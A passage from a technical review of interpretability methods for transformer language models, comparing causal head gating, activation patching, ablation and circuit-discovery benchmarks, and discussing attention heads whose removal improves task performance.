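$$t = \frac{\bar f_{\text{med}} - \bar f_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{med}}/n_{\text{med}} + s^2_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of a group's scores and $n$ is the number of scores in it. The result was t(23.05) = 8.52 for function-vector heads and t(53.77) = 11.18 for the rule tasks, with degrees of freedom in brackets. Fractional degrees of freedom are typical of Welch's version of the test, where they are at least the size of the smaller group minus one. The mediating groups therefore probably had at most 24 and 54 members.

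Differences this large are very unlikely to arise by chance (p is below 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁵), so the two methods agree to some extent. But a difference between group means, unlike a rank correlation, doesn't measure how similarly the methods order the heads. Suppose all 24 mediating heads scored about 0.9, and the other 648 heads had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The t-test would be highly significant, yet about 65 of the other heads would score above 0.9, and the strongest mediating head need not have the highest facilitation score.

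Each head's score is also its maximum over several fits, 10 for each word-pair task and 20 for each rule task. Nam and colleagues took the maximum for both groups of heads, so it doesn't by itself create a difference between them, but it does make a high score less distinctive. If the word-pair tasks resemble the syntax task, where about 70% of heads reached 0.5 in at least one of ten fits, about 17 of 24 randomly chosen heads would reach that score. Fitting only one mask would probably give weaker agreement with patching, because some mediating heads will look irrelevant in that fit.

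Nam and colleagues describe mediation analysis and CHG as complementary. They think mediation analysis has high precision but low sensitivity, so nearly every head it finds matters but it misses many others. They think CHG has the opposite bias and includes too many heads. If they are right, most mediating heads should also be facilitating, but many facilitating heads may not be mediating. The comparison fits this view, but it cannot measure precision or sensitivity because the truly relevant heads are unknown.

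Some of the extra heads on CHG's list may process the prompt's format or its final word. Shuffling the examples' answers changes neither, so patching would give these heads low scores even if the model needs them. To test this, an experimenter could take the intact model and remove the heads that CHG marks as facilitating but patching leaves out. Interchangeable heads would have to be removed together. A large drop in performance would suggest that patching missed these heads, while a small drop would suggest that CHG included too many.

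### A mask whose labels point the wrong way

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, adapted CHG to study why models answer questions that have no answer. They used ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Their score is a margin between two logits at the point where the model is about to respond:

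$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} \mathrm{logit}_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{logit}_t(x)$$

The abstention set $\mathcal{A}$ contains 17 tokens that begin a refusal to answer, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and the commitment set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the rest of the vocabulary. A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin agreed with the model's full response 97.6% of the time.

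Each attention head and each MLP could have a gate. The mask was trained on the margin instead of a target text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_x (2y - 1)\, \Delta(x; G)$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in a batch, and $y$ is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one. The loss therefore falls when the margin rises on answerable questions or falls on unanswerable ones. Gating every component took a lot of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues first selected 72 to 87 candidates per model and left all other components fully open.

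They then applied CHG's two pressures, labeling a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed above 0.5 under removal pressure and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed below 0.5 under retention pressure. They included a component in the circuit only if it had the same label in at least 8 of 10 seeds.

The circuits contained a median of 5.2% of all components, and about a quarter of those in the circuits were MLPs. The labels were much more stable than in the original CHG experiments. In three models, doubling the number of candidates changed the circuit by at most one component. This may be partly because most of the model was left open during the fit, so the optimiser had fewer combinations to search.

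Nguyen and colleagues then removed the circuit's components on 1,500 held-out questions per model. They used AUROC to measure how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of components from outside the circuit, each the same size as the circuit. The table gives averages over the ten models, with flips as percentages of all questions.

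| Components removed | Change in AUROC | Flips from abstaining to answering | Flips from answering to abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment-promoting | −0.17 | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| Abstention-promoting | −0.03 | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Random sets | −0.069 | – | – |

The drop in AUROC supports the label "commitment-promoting", but the flips between answering and abstaining contradict it. Removing components that promote commitment should make a model abstain more often, but on balance only Gemma 3 4B did. The other nine models answered more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, 60% of questions flipped to an answer and none to an abstention.

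The gradient of the loss explains how this can happen. Let $v_k(x)$ be the amount that component $k$ adds directly to the margin on question $x$, and let $z_k$ be the logit of its gate. With equal numbers of both kinds of question and all other gates fixed,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial z_k} \propto -\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{answerable}}[v_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unanswerable}}[v_k]\big)$$

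The gate opens if the component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whether the contributions are positive or negative. Adding the same constant to $v_k$ on every question would leave the gradient unchanged, but it would change how removing the component affects every margin.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes the model towards answering, yet the fit labels it abstention-promoting. Reversing the signs gives a component that could produce the surprising flips. The component in the following invented case lowers the margin on both kinds of question, but more on unanswerable ones.

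| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in the intact model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Component's contribution | −0.3 | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| Margin after removal | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The contribution is higher on the answerable question, so the fit labels the component commitment-promoting. Removing the component narrows the gap between the two kinds of question, the kind of change that lowers AUROC. The removal also raises both margins, and the model now answers the unanswerable question.

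This account covers only direct contributions to the margin. Removing a component also changes what later layers compute, and general damage to the model probably also makes answering more likely. The commitment set is the whole vocabulary apart from 17 tokens, so a badly disrupted model is likely to have its highest logit in that set. Counting the flips after random removals would show how large this effect is.

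Strengthening the commitment-promoting components did have the effect their name suggests. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the components' outputs by 3, the rate of false abstention fell from 0.320 to 0.210, and the rate of false commitment rose from 0.296 to 0.418. On average, both removing and strengthening the components made the models more likely to answer. If the margin depended linearly on the components' strength, the two interventions would have moved it in opposite directions. The effect of removing a component therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of strengthening it.

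The abstention-promoting labels also fail to predict AUROC. Removing the components with this label separated the questions slightly less well, as measured by AUROC, even though the fit had closed their gates because doing so lowered the loss. The loss falls as the average gap between margins grows, while AUROC depends only on the order of the margins, so one can improve while the other gets worse.

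A gate label is therefore a prediction about the quantity in the loss. Nam and colleagues used log-probability both to train their gates and to score the ablations, which gave the labels the best chance of matching the ablation results. Nguyen and colleagues trained on a difference between two groups of questions but counted flips on individual questions, which can go in the opposite direction from the one the label suggests.

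### Benchmarks for circuit search

Benchmarks that compare masks with patching measure which method finds the better circuit, not whether both find the same one.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues made an early comparison of ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and cuts those with little effect, with an adapted version of subnetwork probing. They changed the probing mask to gate heads and MLPs, match the intact model's output, and blend each component's clean output with its output on a corrupted prompt. On an induction task, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", ACDC did better with both corrupted and zero replacements, though with zeros its advantage was slight and appeared only in circuits of more than 20 connections.

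The choice of replacement activations mattered more for two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC did poorly on both when it used activations from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the true circuits perfectly at any threshold when it used zeros.

A year later, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) reported better results with a learned mask in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Their method, Edge Pruning, replaces closed connections with corrupted outputs. For the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates, they fitted the mask on 200 prompts and tested it on 36,084. Their circuits in GPT-2 small matched the intact model as well as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer connections. On simpler tasks, the advantage appeared mainly in very small circuits. Edge Pruning also recovered the two compiled circuits perfectly.

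The 2023 and 2024 masks gate different things, which probably explains much of the improvement. Subnetwork probing has to keep all of a head's connections or none, while Edge Pruning can keep a few. A mask over whole heads is therefore at a disadvantage in any comparison that counts connections. CHG, which none of these benchmarks includes, would have the same disadvantage.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests many methods on the same prompts, each with a fixed counterfactual partner. Its measure of faithfulness is the share of the intact model's score that a circuit $C$ recovers when everything outside it takes its output from the partner prompt:

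$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference, $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Results at a single circuit size can flatter a method, so the benchmark also averages the distance from perfect faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, where $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the connections:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

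The table gives the circuit-model distance (CMD) for GPT-2 small and for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small model from 2024. The best possible CMD is 0. The last column is for a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit. It gives the AUROC for distinguishing connections inside that circuit from those outside it, so higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUROC) |
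|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over several gradient steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching with mean replacements | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

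On GPT-2 small, the mask and the main patching methods do almost equally well. On the other tests, exact patching does much worse than the learned mask, although it measures each effect directly instead of estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for exact patching because it is slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many connections together. Interactions between connections can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary attribution patching beats the mask on multiple choice even though the mask adjusts many connections at once.

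For GPT-2 small, switching attribution patching from counterfactual to mean replacements raises CMD from 0.03 to 0.29, which is far more than any difference between the mask and patching. The benchmark evaluates every circuit with counterfactual replacements, so it favours methods that also use them to find circuits. Mean replacements did slightly better on the known circuit.

Node-level scores also performed poorly. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 when it scored whole components and 0.03 when it scored connections (lower is better). This is probably because the benchmark measures circuit size in connections, and each component adds many of them.

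Two methods can have equal scores and still choose different connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the circuits that ACDC and attribution patching found on its text-copying task. Their overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.594 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.315 in the one-billion-parameter model. Both methods are forms of patching, so a mask shouldn't have to match either of them more closely than they match each other.

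The ranking of methods also depends on the task. Averaging gradients over several steps was among the best approaches in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. But on the copying task, in the four larger Pythia models, the circuits found this way preserved only 2% to 15% of the intact model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size preserved 79% to 99%.

Combining a mask with patching can help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a method that initializes Edge Pruning's gates with attribution-patching scores, and a hybrid that averages the resulting scores with those of three attribution methods. The table gives the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher for circuits that perform well, even if they outperform the intact model.

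| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, several steps | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Edge Pruning started from those scores | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Values above 1 mean that the circuits, on average across their sizes, preferred the right answer more strongly than the intact model did. The distance from the intact model improved much less. It stayed at 0.03 and 0.02 on the indirect-object tasks and fell from 0.08 to 0.04 on multiple choice. The mask seems to have done more to add connections that help performance than to improve the description of the model. Without a comparison to Edge Pruning from a neutral start, it's unclear how much the patching scores contributed.

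### Ablation and patching on the same heads

Two studies from 2026 test whether heads that matter under patching also matter under ablation. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen searched for small sets of heads that do well on both tests. Each prompt to Pythia-410M contained 200 symbols, all Bs or Cs, and asked for one of two words, such as "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured the count effect $\Delta$, the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

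They intervened on a set of heads at the final token. Ablation set the heads' outputs to zero, and patching replaced them with their average outputs at the other count. The two scores are

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|} \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the shift that patching causes. Recovery is the average over both directions. A score of 1 is perfect on either test.

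| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery | Removal with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected sets, so depth alone can't explain the difference. However, Li and colleagues selected heads for their combined score on both tests, which favours agreement. Selecting heads by sensitivity alone gave slightly higher removal scores, but recovery scores were 0.083 to 0.111 lower for three of the four orderings. The best sets for the two tests are therefore similar but not identical.

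A second task gives better evidence because the heads were not selected on it. The prompts contained 16 short reports, and the model had to say whether more of them supported one state, such as an item being open, than the opposite state. Li and colleagues reused eight heads they had selected on symbolic prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers. The removal score was 0.428 and the recovery score was 0.463, compared with 0.059 and 0.072 for random heads. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads lowered it by 0.8. In a separate run with more test prompts, removal and recovery were also within 0.05 of each other in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2.

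Li and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this closeness. Let $F$ be the sum of the selected heads' direct contributions to the count effect. If the indirect consequences of either intervention are at most $\varepsilon$, the measured effects of ablation and patching both lie within $\varepsilon$ of $F$, so they differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference when there are 150 Bs and 3 when there are 50. Zeroing the head removes both contributions, so the count effect shrinks by 2. Patching in the output from the other count also shifts the score by 2. On a single prompt with 150 Bs, zeroing the head would instead lower the logit difference by 5, because it would also remove the 3 that the head adds at either count. This constant output is one of the main reasons zero-ablation and patching disagree, and scoring the difference between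 two conditions cancels it.

The small indirect effects probably depend on the choice of position. An intervention at the final token leaves the heads' outputs at earlier tokens unchanged, so it disturbs less of the later computation than removing the heads at every token. Across 500 sampled sets per ordering, the sum of direct contributions correlated with the effect of ablation at 0.84 to 0.92 and with the effects of patching at 0.76 to 0.88. The selected sets also kept much of their effect under eight replacement rules, with removal scores of at least 0.52 and recovery scores of at least 0.57.

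Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used patching only to rank heads and ablation only to test the ranking. They studied 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. The prompts spelled the patterns out in words or symbols after three solved examples. They corrupted the prompts by replacing the first part of each pattern with random choices among its symbols. They ranked heads highest if patching them from the clean run raised the probability of the right answer.

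In most models, each head's patching effect was estimated by attribution patching. A check against exact patching in Llama 3.1 70B gave a correlation of 0.983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. Heads were then set to zero one after another, from the top of the ranking down, and the damage was compared with that from removing the same number of random heads.

In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 125 of 5,120 heads cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Across the 17 models, the largest average loss beyond random removal was 42.6 percentage points, with 12.5% of heads removed. Removing the heads ranked highest by patching reduced accuracy more than random removal in every model. When heads were instead ranked by how closely their outputs resembled human brain activity during the same task, the largest loss was only 12.8 points.

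This is strong evidence that the heads ranked highest by patching also matter under zero-ablation. The evidence is weaker for lower-ranked heads. Removing 800 random heads from Llama 3.1 70B lowered its median accuracy below 50%, so the model relies on many heads that patching doesn't rank near the top. Removing the 800 heads ranked highest by patching lowered accuracy to zero, well below guessing, which suggests that the model no longer chose any of the four options reliably. Some of the damage was therefore probably to general abilities rather than pattern completion.

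Random removal can also be a harsher control than it seems. Some heads in this model attend to the symbol that stands out in a pattern, such as the single B in AAABAAA. Removing the 800 heads that best fit this description left accuracy at 63.5%, much higher than after removing 800 random heads. A random set of that size will usually include some essential heads. Matching random sets by layer, as Li and colleagues did, reduces one source of such differences.

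*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also used random sets of heads from the same layers, to test a mask that chooses which heads to patch. Patching the selected heads, 2.8% to 4.2% of the total in three models, changed the models' reports more than patching equally large random sets did. The study selected separate sets for increasing and suppressing the reports, since a set that works in one direction may not work in the other.

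Ablation and patching can agree on some heads and disagree on others in the same model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applied both methods to a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a multiplication dataset, the heads numbered 0 and 1 in each layer had their largest effects in layers 12 and 13 under both methods. For the heads numbered 2, the largest effect was in layer 0 under ablation but in layer 6 under patching. An early head may prepare the input for all later layers, so removing it is very damaging even if it carries little of the difference between two inputs.

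### Conditions for agreement

The table separates measured comparisons from those inferred from how the methods work. The inferred comparisons assume the same prompts and the same score for every method.

| Condition | Expected or observed agreement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with top CHG scores, closed inside G+ and scored by log-probability | Effects go in the direction that the labels predict | Measured by Nam and colleagues |
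| Heads found by patching, compared with their highest CHG score over many fits | Higher facilitation on average; no rank correlation reported | Measured by Nam and colleagues |
| Heads at the top of a patching ranking, zero-ablated together | More damage than random heads in all 17 models | Measured by Pinier and colleagues |
| Ablation and patching at the final token, scored by a difference between two conditions | Similar removal and recovery scores | Measured by Li and colleagues |
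| Mask and patching over connections, with the same counterfactual replacements | Equal circuit quality on GPT-2's indirect-object task, but not on every task | Measured by Mueller and colleagues |
| Gates fitted to one quantity and ablations scored by another | The direction can be the opposite of what the label's name suggests | Measured by Nguyen and colleagues |
| Head with no substitute whose output varies with the detail that the prompts change | All methods should detect it | Inferred |
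| Head that supplies a constant the model needs | CHG and zero-ablation should detect it; mean-ablation and patching should not | Inferred |
| Interchangeable heads | Removing or noising one head at a time should miss them; denoising should find them all; a mask that favours few open heads may keep only one | Inferred |
| Heads needed for the prompt's format or language, which both prompts share | CHG and zero-ablation should detect them; patching should not | Inferred |

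## Heads whose removal helps

In causal head gating (CHG), a head is "interfering" if its gate stays closed under retention pressure, because the target text is more probable without the head. Such a head probably lowers the loss on other text. Training lowers the average loss over a huge range of text, so gradient descent should weaken a head that does harm everywhere.

Removing a head may help because the head promotes a competing answer, for example by copying a recent name when the other name is right. The head may also serve a different task that needs the opposite behaviour. Or it may make the model less confident. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01, and a head changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss rises by about 0.1 nats when the model is right and falls by 2.3 nats when it is wrong, so the head lowers the average loss if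 the model is wrong more than 4% of the time. On a narrow dataset that the model nearly always gets right, the same head raises the average loss.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

In one well-understood case, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that two heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, work against the right answer on the indirect-object task. These negative name movers attend to names, as ordinary name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the researchers applied the heads' value and output matrices to a name, that name was among the five most suppressed tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that the heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid high loss when it is wrong.

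A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what the layer-10 head does on ordinary text:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including "war", more probable.

To test how much of the head's behaviour this describes, the researchers kept only the part of its output that lowers the logits of the words it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the full head's effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence.

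Mean-ablating the head raises the loss on ordinary text, so the head is useful there. On the indirect-object task, earlier layers copy the right answer, and the head makes that answer less likely through the same mechanism that helps on ordinary text. Labeling the head "interfering" would be correct for this task but would not explain why the model has it.

The head also makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads do the opposite. This fits the hedging theory, but McDougall and colleagues say it may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying. They suggest checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying heads during training.

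The harm also varies with model size. According to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, copy-suppression heads lower the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, or about 25% of the lead that remains. In Pythia-12B, they lower it by only 0.2 logits, or about 5%.

### Heads that copy the wrong name

Early in training, Pythia models go through a period when they rank the repeated name above the correct one, which is a clear case of a competing answer (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026, *Copying Before Suppression*). After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher on only 32% of prompts.

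They replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement helped the right name, 21 of 144 in this model. They then replaced the outputs of all the selected heads at the final token with averages from prompts without a repeated name. On held-out names and templates, this raised the logit difference by 0.80 in this model, 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B.

That result shows the heads were harmful, but not what they were doing. To find out, Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that the heads read at its first mention and left the rest of the prompt's computation unchanged. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy names.

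The loss on general text kept falling throughout this period, so a model can get better overall while getting worse at one task. The head that most strongly lowers the repeated name in the fully trained 160M model had barely developed at this stage, with less than 1% of its attention on the repeated mention. Copying came before suppression, which fits the naive-copying theory but doesn't directly test it for GPT-2's negative name movers, because the Pythia head lowers the wrong name and so helps with the task.

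### How rarely the label repeats

A head that always works against a task should be classified as interfering in every CHG fit. Nam and colleagues found almost no such heads. The table gives the range across their four Llama models, as a percentage of heads, over ten seeds.

| Task | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.0 to 0.2 | 51.3 to 59.2 |
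| Commonsense | 0.0 to 0.6 | 22.2 to 55.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.1 to 1.3 | 13.8 to 47.2 |

The highest figure in the first column, 1.3%, is about nine of the 672 heads in Llama 3.2 3B. Consistently facilitating heads were more common in every task.

The syntax results are close to what chance would give. In an average syntax fit, at most about 11% of heads can be interfering. If each fit labeled a random 8% of heads as interfering, about 57% of heads would be labeled at least once in ten fits, and almost none would be labeled every time. A single fit is therefore weak evidence that a particular head is harmful, although this doesn't prove that the labels are random.

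Even when interference is real, different fits can label different heads as interfering. Suppose three heads each lower a copied word's logit by 1, and the loss is lowest when the total reduction is 2. With all three open, closing any one of them lowers the loss, but closing a second raises it again. Each fit therefore labels one head as interfering, and which head it labels depends on the seed.

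How much harm a head does can also depend on heads of a different kind. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, the two negative heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. A mask that closes the name movers would therefore make the negative heads look much less harmful.

### Improving a task by removing up to three heads

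A more direct test is to remove a few heads from the intact model and see whether it does better on new questions. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, did this in October 2026 with three instruction-tuned models of about three billion parameters. They used zero-ablation and a simple search:

1. Remove each head separately and measure accuracy on a discovery set.
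2. Keep the ten heads whose removal gives the best results.
3. Test every combination of one, two or three of these heads, 175 in all, and choose the best.
4. Fix the choice and measure accuracy on separate test questions.

The table gives test accuracy in percent before and after removal. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text.

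| Task | Test questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 500 | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All twelve results improved. The test questions weren't used to choose the heads, so the gains can't come just from fitting the discovery set. The gains on MBPP could be chance, since SmolLM3 solved a net of only eight more problems and Qwen nine, but the gains on BoolQ and the 13-point gain on arithmetic are too large for that.

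A higher score after removing a head might mean that the model calculates better, or only that it states its answer in the form the scorer accepts. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter say that their experiments don't show what the removed heads compute. They also leave open whether a different discovery sample would lead to the same heads.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. Zeroing a few heads with extreme SHAP values raised accuracy on some tasks, but accuracy collapsed once the number of zeroed heads passed a threshold, which was 100 to 400 heads in two tasks on a 3B model.

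### How training can produce a harmful head

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter also prove that successful training can produce a head whose removal improves a task. Their example has two tasks and three random signals, $U$, $V$ and $W$, each equal to 1 or −1:

| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(U, V, 0)$ | $bV$ |
| B | $(U, 0, W)$ | $aU + cW$ |

Task A should ignore $U$, while task B should multiply it by $a$. The model is a single attention layer with three heads, simplified so that its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w_0 x_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Each weight is the sum of the three heads' contributions. The mean squared errors are

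$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2 \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally gives $w_1 = b$, $w_2 = c$ and the compromise $w_0 = a/2$. If $a = 2$, each task still has an error of 1.

The best weights could come from different heads, and gradient descent determines which head supplies them. A head's contribution to a weight is roughly a product of four parameters, and each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. When the parameters start at very small random values, one head begins growing quickly before the others and supplies nearly the whole weight while they are still small. Each signal therefore ends up in one head, with every head equally likely.

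With probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$, the head that carries $U$ carries neither $V$ nor $W$. In that case, removing the head sets $w_0$ to almost 0 and leaves the other weights nearly unchanged. With $a = 2$, the error on task A falls from 1 to 0, but the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. The head harms A even though training found the best weights for the two tasks together.

The conflict arises because the model must use the same $w_0$ for both tasks. The zeros in the input show which task it is, but a weighted sum cannot use that information to change $w_0$. A language model can adjust its computation to the task, so it should face fewer such conflicts. The theory also predicts that if removing a head improves performance on one task, it will hurt performance on some other task. The experiments don't test this prediction because they measured each set of heads only on its own task. Nguyen,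 Bair and Kolter present the theory as one possible mechanism, not as the cause of the gains in the table.

### Switching off heads behind confident errors

Ren and colleagues used CHG to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Their method, CoCHI (Class-oriented Causal Head Intervention), sorts a model's multiple-choice answers into four groups by whether they are right and whether their probability is at least 0.5. It then fits CHG separately to each group, using at most ten questions and the model's own answers as targets.

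To choose which heads to remove, CoCHI takes the facilitating heads from the confident errors and every head that is *not* facilitating from the confident correct answers. It combines the two lists, ranks the heads by the larger of their two gates, and sets the outputs of the top few to zero for every question. Ren and colleagues describe six to eight heads as a good number in general, but their appendix lists ten for Llama 3.1 8B and eight for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They chose these numbers to minimise calibration error without losing more than 1% of accuracy.

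Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The main comparison is with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number. This changes the model's confidence but not its preferred answer, so accuracy is the same as for the intact model. Each cell gives the temperature scaling result first, then the CoCHI result.

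| Benchmark | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama ECE | Gemma accuracy (%) | Gemma ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.1 → 61.2 | 0.057 → 0.049 | 66.5 → 67.3 | 0.066 → 0.060 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 57.5 → 57.7 | 0.056 → 0.037 | 56.1 → 58.7 | 0.056 → 0.038 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 68.3 → 67.0 | 0.062 → 0.052 | 60.8 → 60.9 | 0.069 → 0.043 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 73.6 → 73.1 | 0.120 → 0.096 | 77.1 → 78.9 | 0.178 → 0.172 |
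| SciQ (science) | 87.9 → 90.2 | 0.035 → 0.033 | 91.7 → 93.5 | 0.058 → 0.056 |

Mistral shows the same pattern. Its ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.085 on MMLU, from 0.060 to 0.038 on MedMCQA and from 0.076 to 0.073 on SciQ, and accuracy changed by about one point or less.

The improvements are consistent in direction, but many are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, CoCHI raises Llama's MMLU accuracy by 1.1 points, but accuracy with CoCHI has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Calibration also improved more for hesitant correct answers than for the confident errors the method targets.

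Ren and colleagues also tried other masks on Llama and MMLU, where guessing would give 25%:

| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating for confident errors | 20.4 | 0.475 |
| Not facilitating for confident correct answers | 23.9 | 0.152 |
| "Interfering" for confident correct answers | 42.7 | 0.069 |
| Both lists, without the limit on number | 21.9 | 0.385 |
| Random heads | 21.1 | 0.433 |
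| CoCHI | 61.2 | 0.049 |

The first row suggests that the heads that contribute to confident errors are largely the same heads the model needs to produce any answer, including those that process the question. A contrastive fit, which preserves correct answers while removing errors, would be a more natural way to separate the two groups.

The random heads are probably not a fair control for CoCHI. Removing ten random heads out of 1,024 should not reduce a model to guessing, so the random sets were presumably matched in size to one of the much larger masks. Without random sets of ten heads, chosen with the same search over set sizes, it is hard to tell how much the CHG labels contribute to the result.

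### The same name for different gates

In the third row of that table, removing the heads that Ren and colleagues call "interfering" lowered accuracy from about 60% to 43%. This seems to contradict the label, since removing heads that interfere with correct answers should raise accuracy. The explanation begins with their definition of the term.

They call one fitted gate a head's "necessary" score and the other its "sufficient" score, and label a head interfering if its necessary score is low and its sufficient score is high. The necessary score comes from the fit with $\lambda = +0.1$. They describe this setting as pressure to remove heads, but under the loss they print, it is pressure to retain them.

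The mask results and the large drop in accuracy suggest that the code followed the text rather than the printed loss, with the necessary score equal to $G^-$ and the sufficient score equal to $G^+$. If the code had followed the printed loss, an "interfering" head would be closed under retention pressure and open under removal pressure. Nam and colleagues found that pattern to be rare, so removing those heads should have had little effect.

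| $G^+$ (retention pressure) | $G^-$ (removal pressure) | Label in CHG | Label in CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | facilitating | facilitating |
| open | closed | irrelevant | interfering |
| closed | closed | interfering | irrelevant |

CoCHI therefore uses CHG's labels "interfering" and "irrelevant" the other way round. The drop to 43% came from removing the heads that CHG calls irrelevant, so it is no evidence against CHG's interfering label. It does show that removing all the "irrelevant" heads can matter, probably because a fit to ten questions can't identify every head that other questions need.

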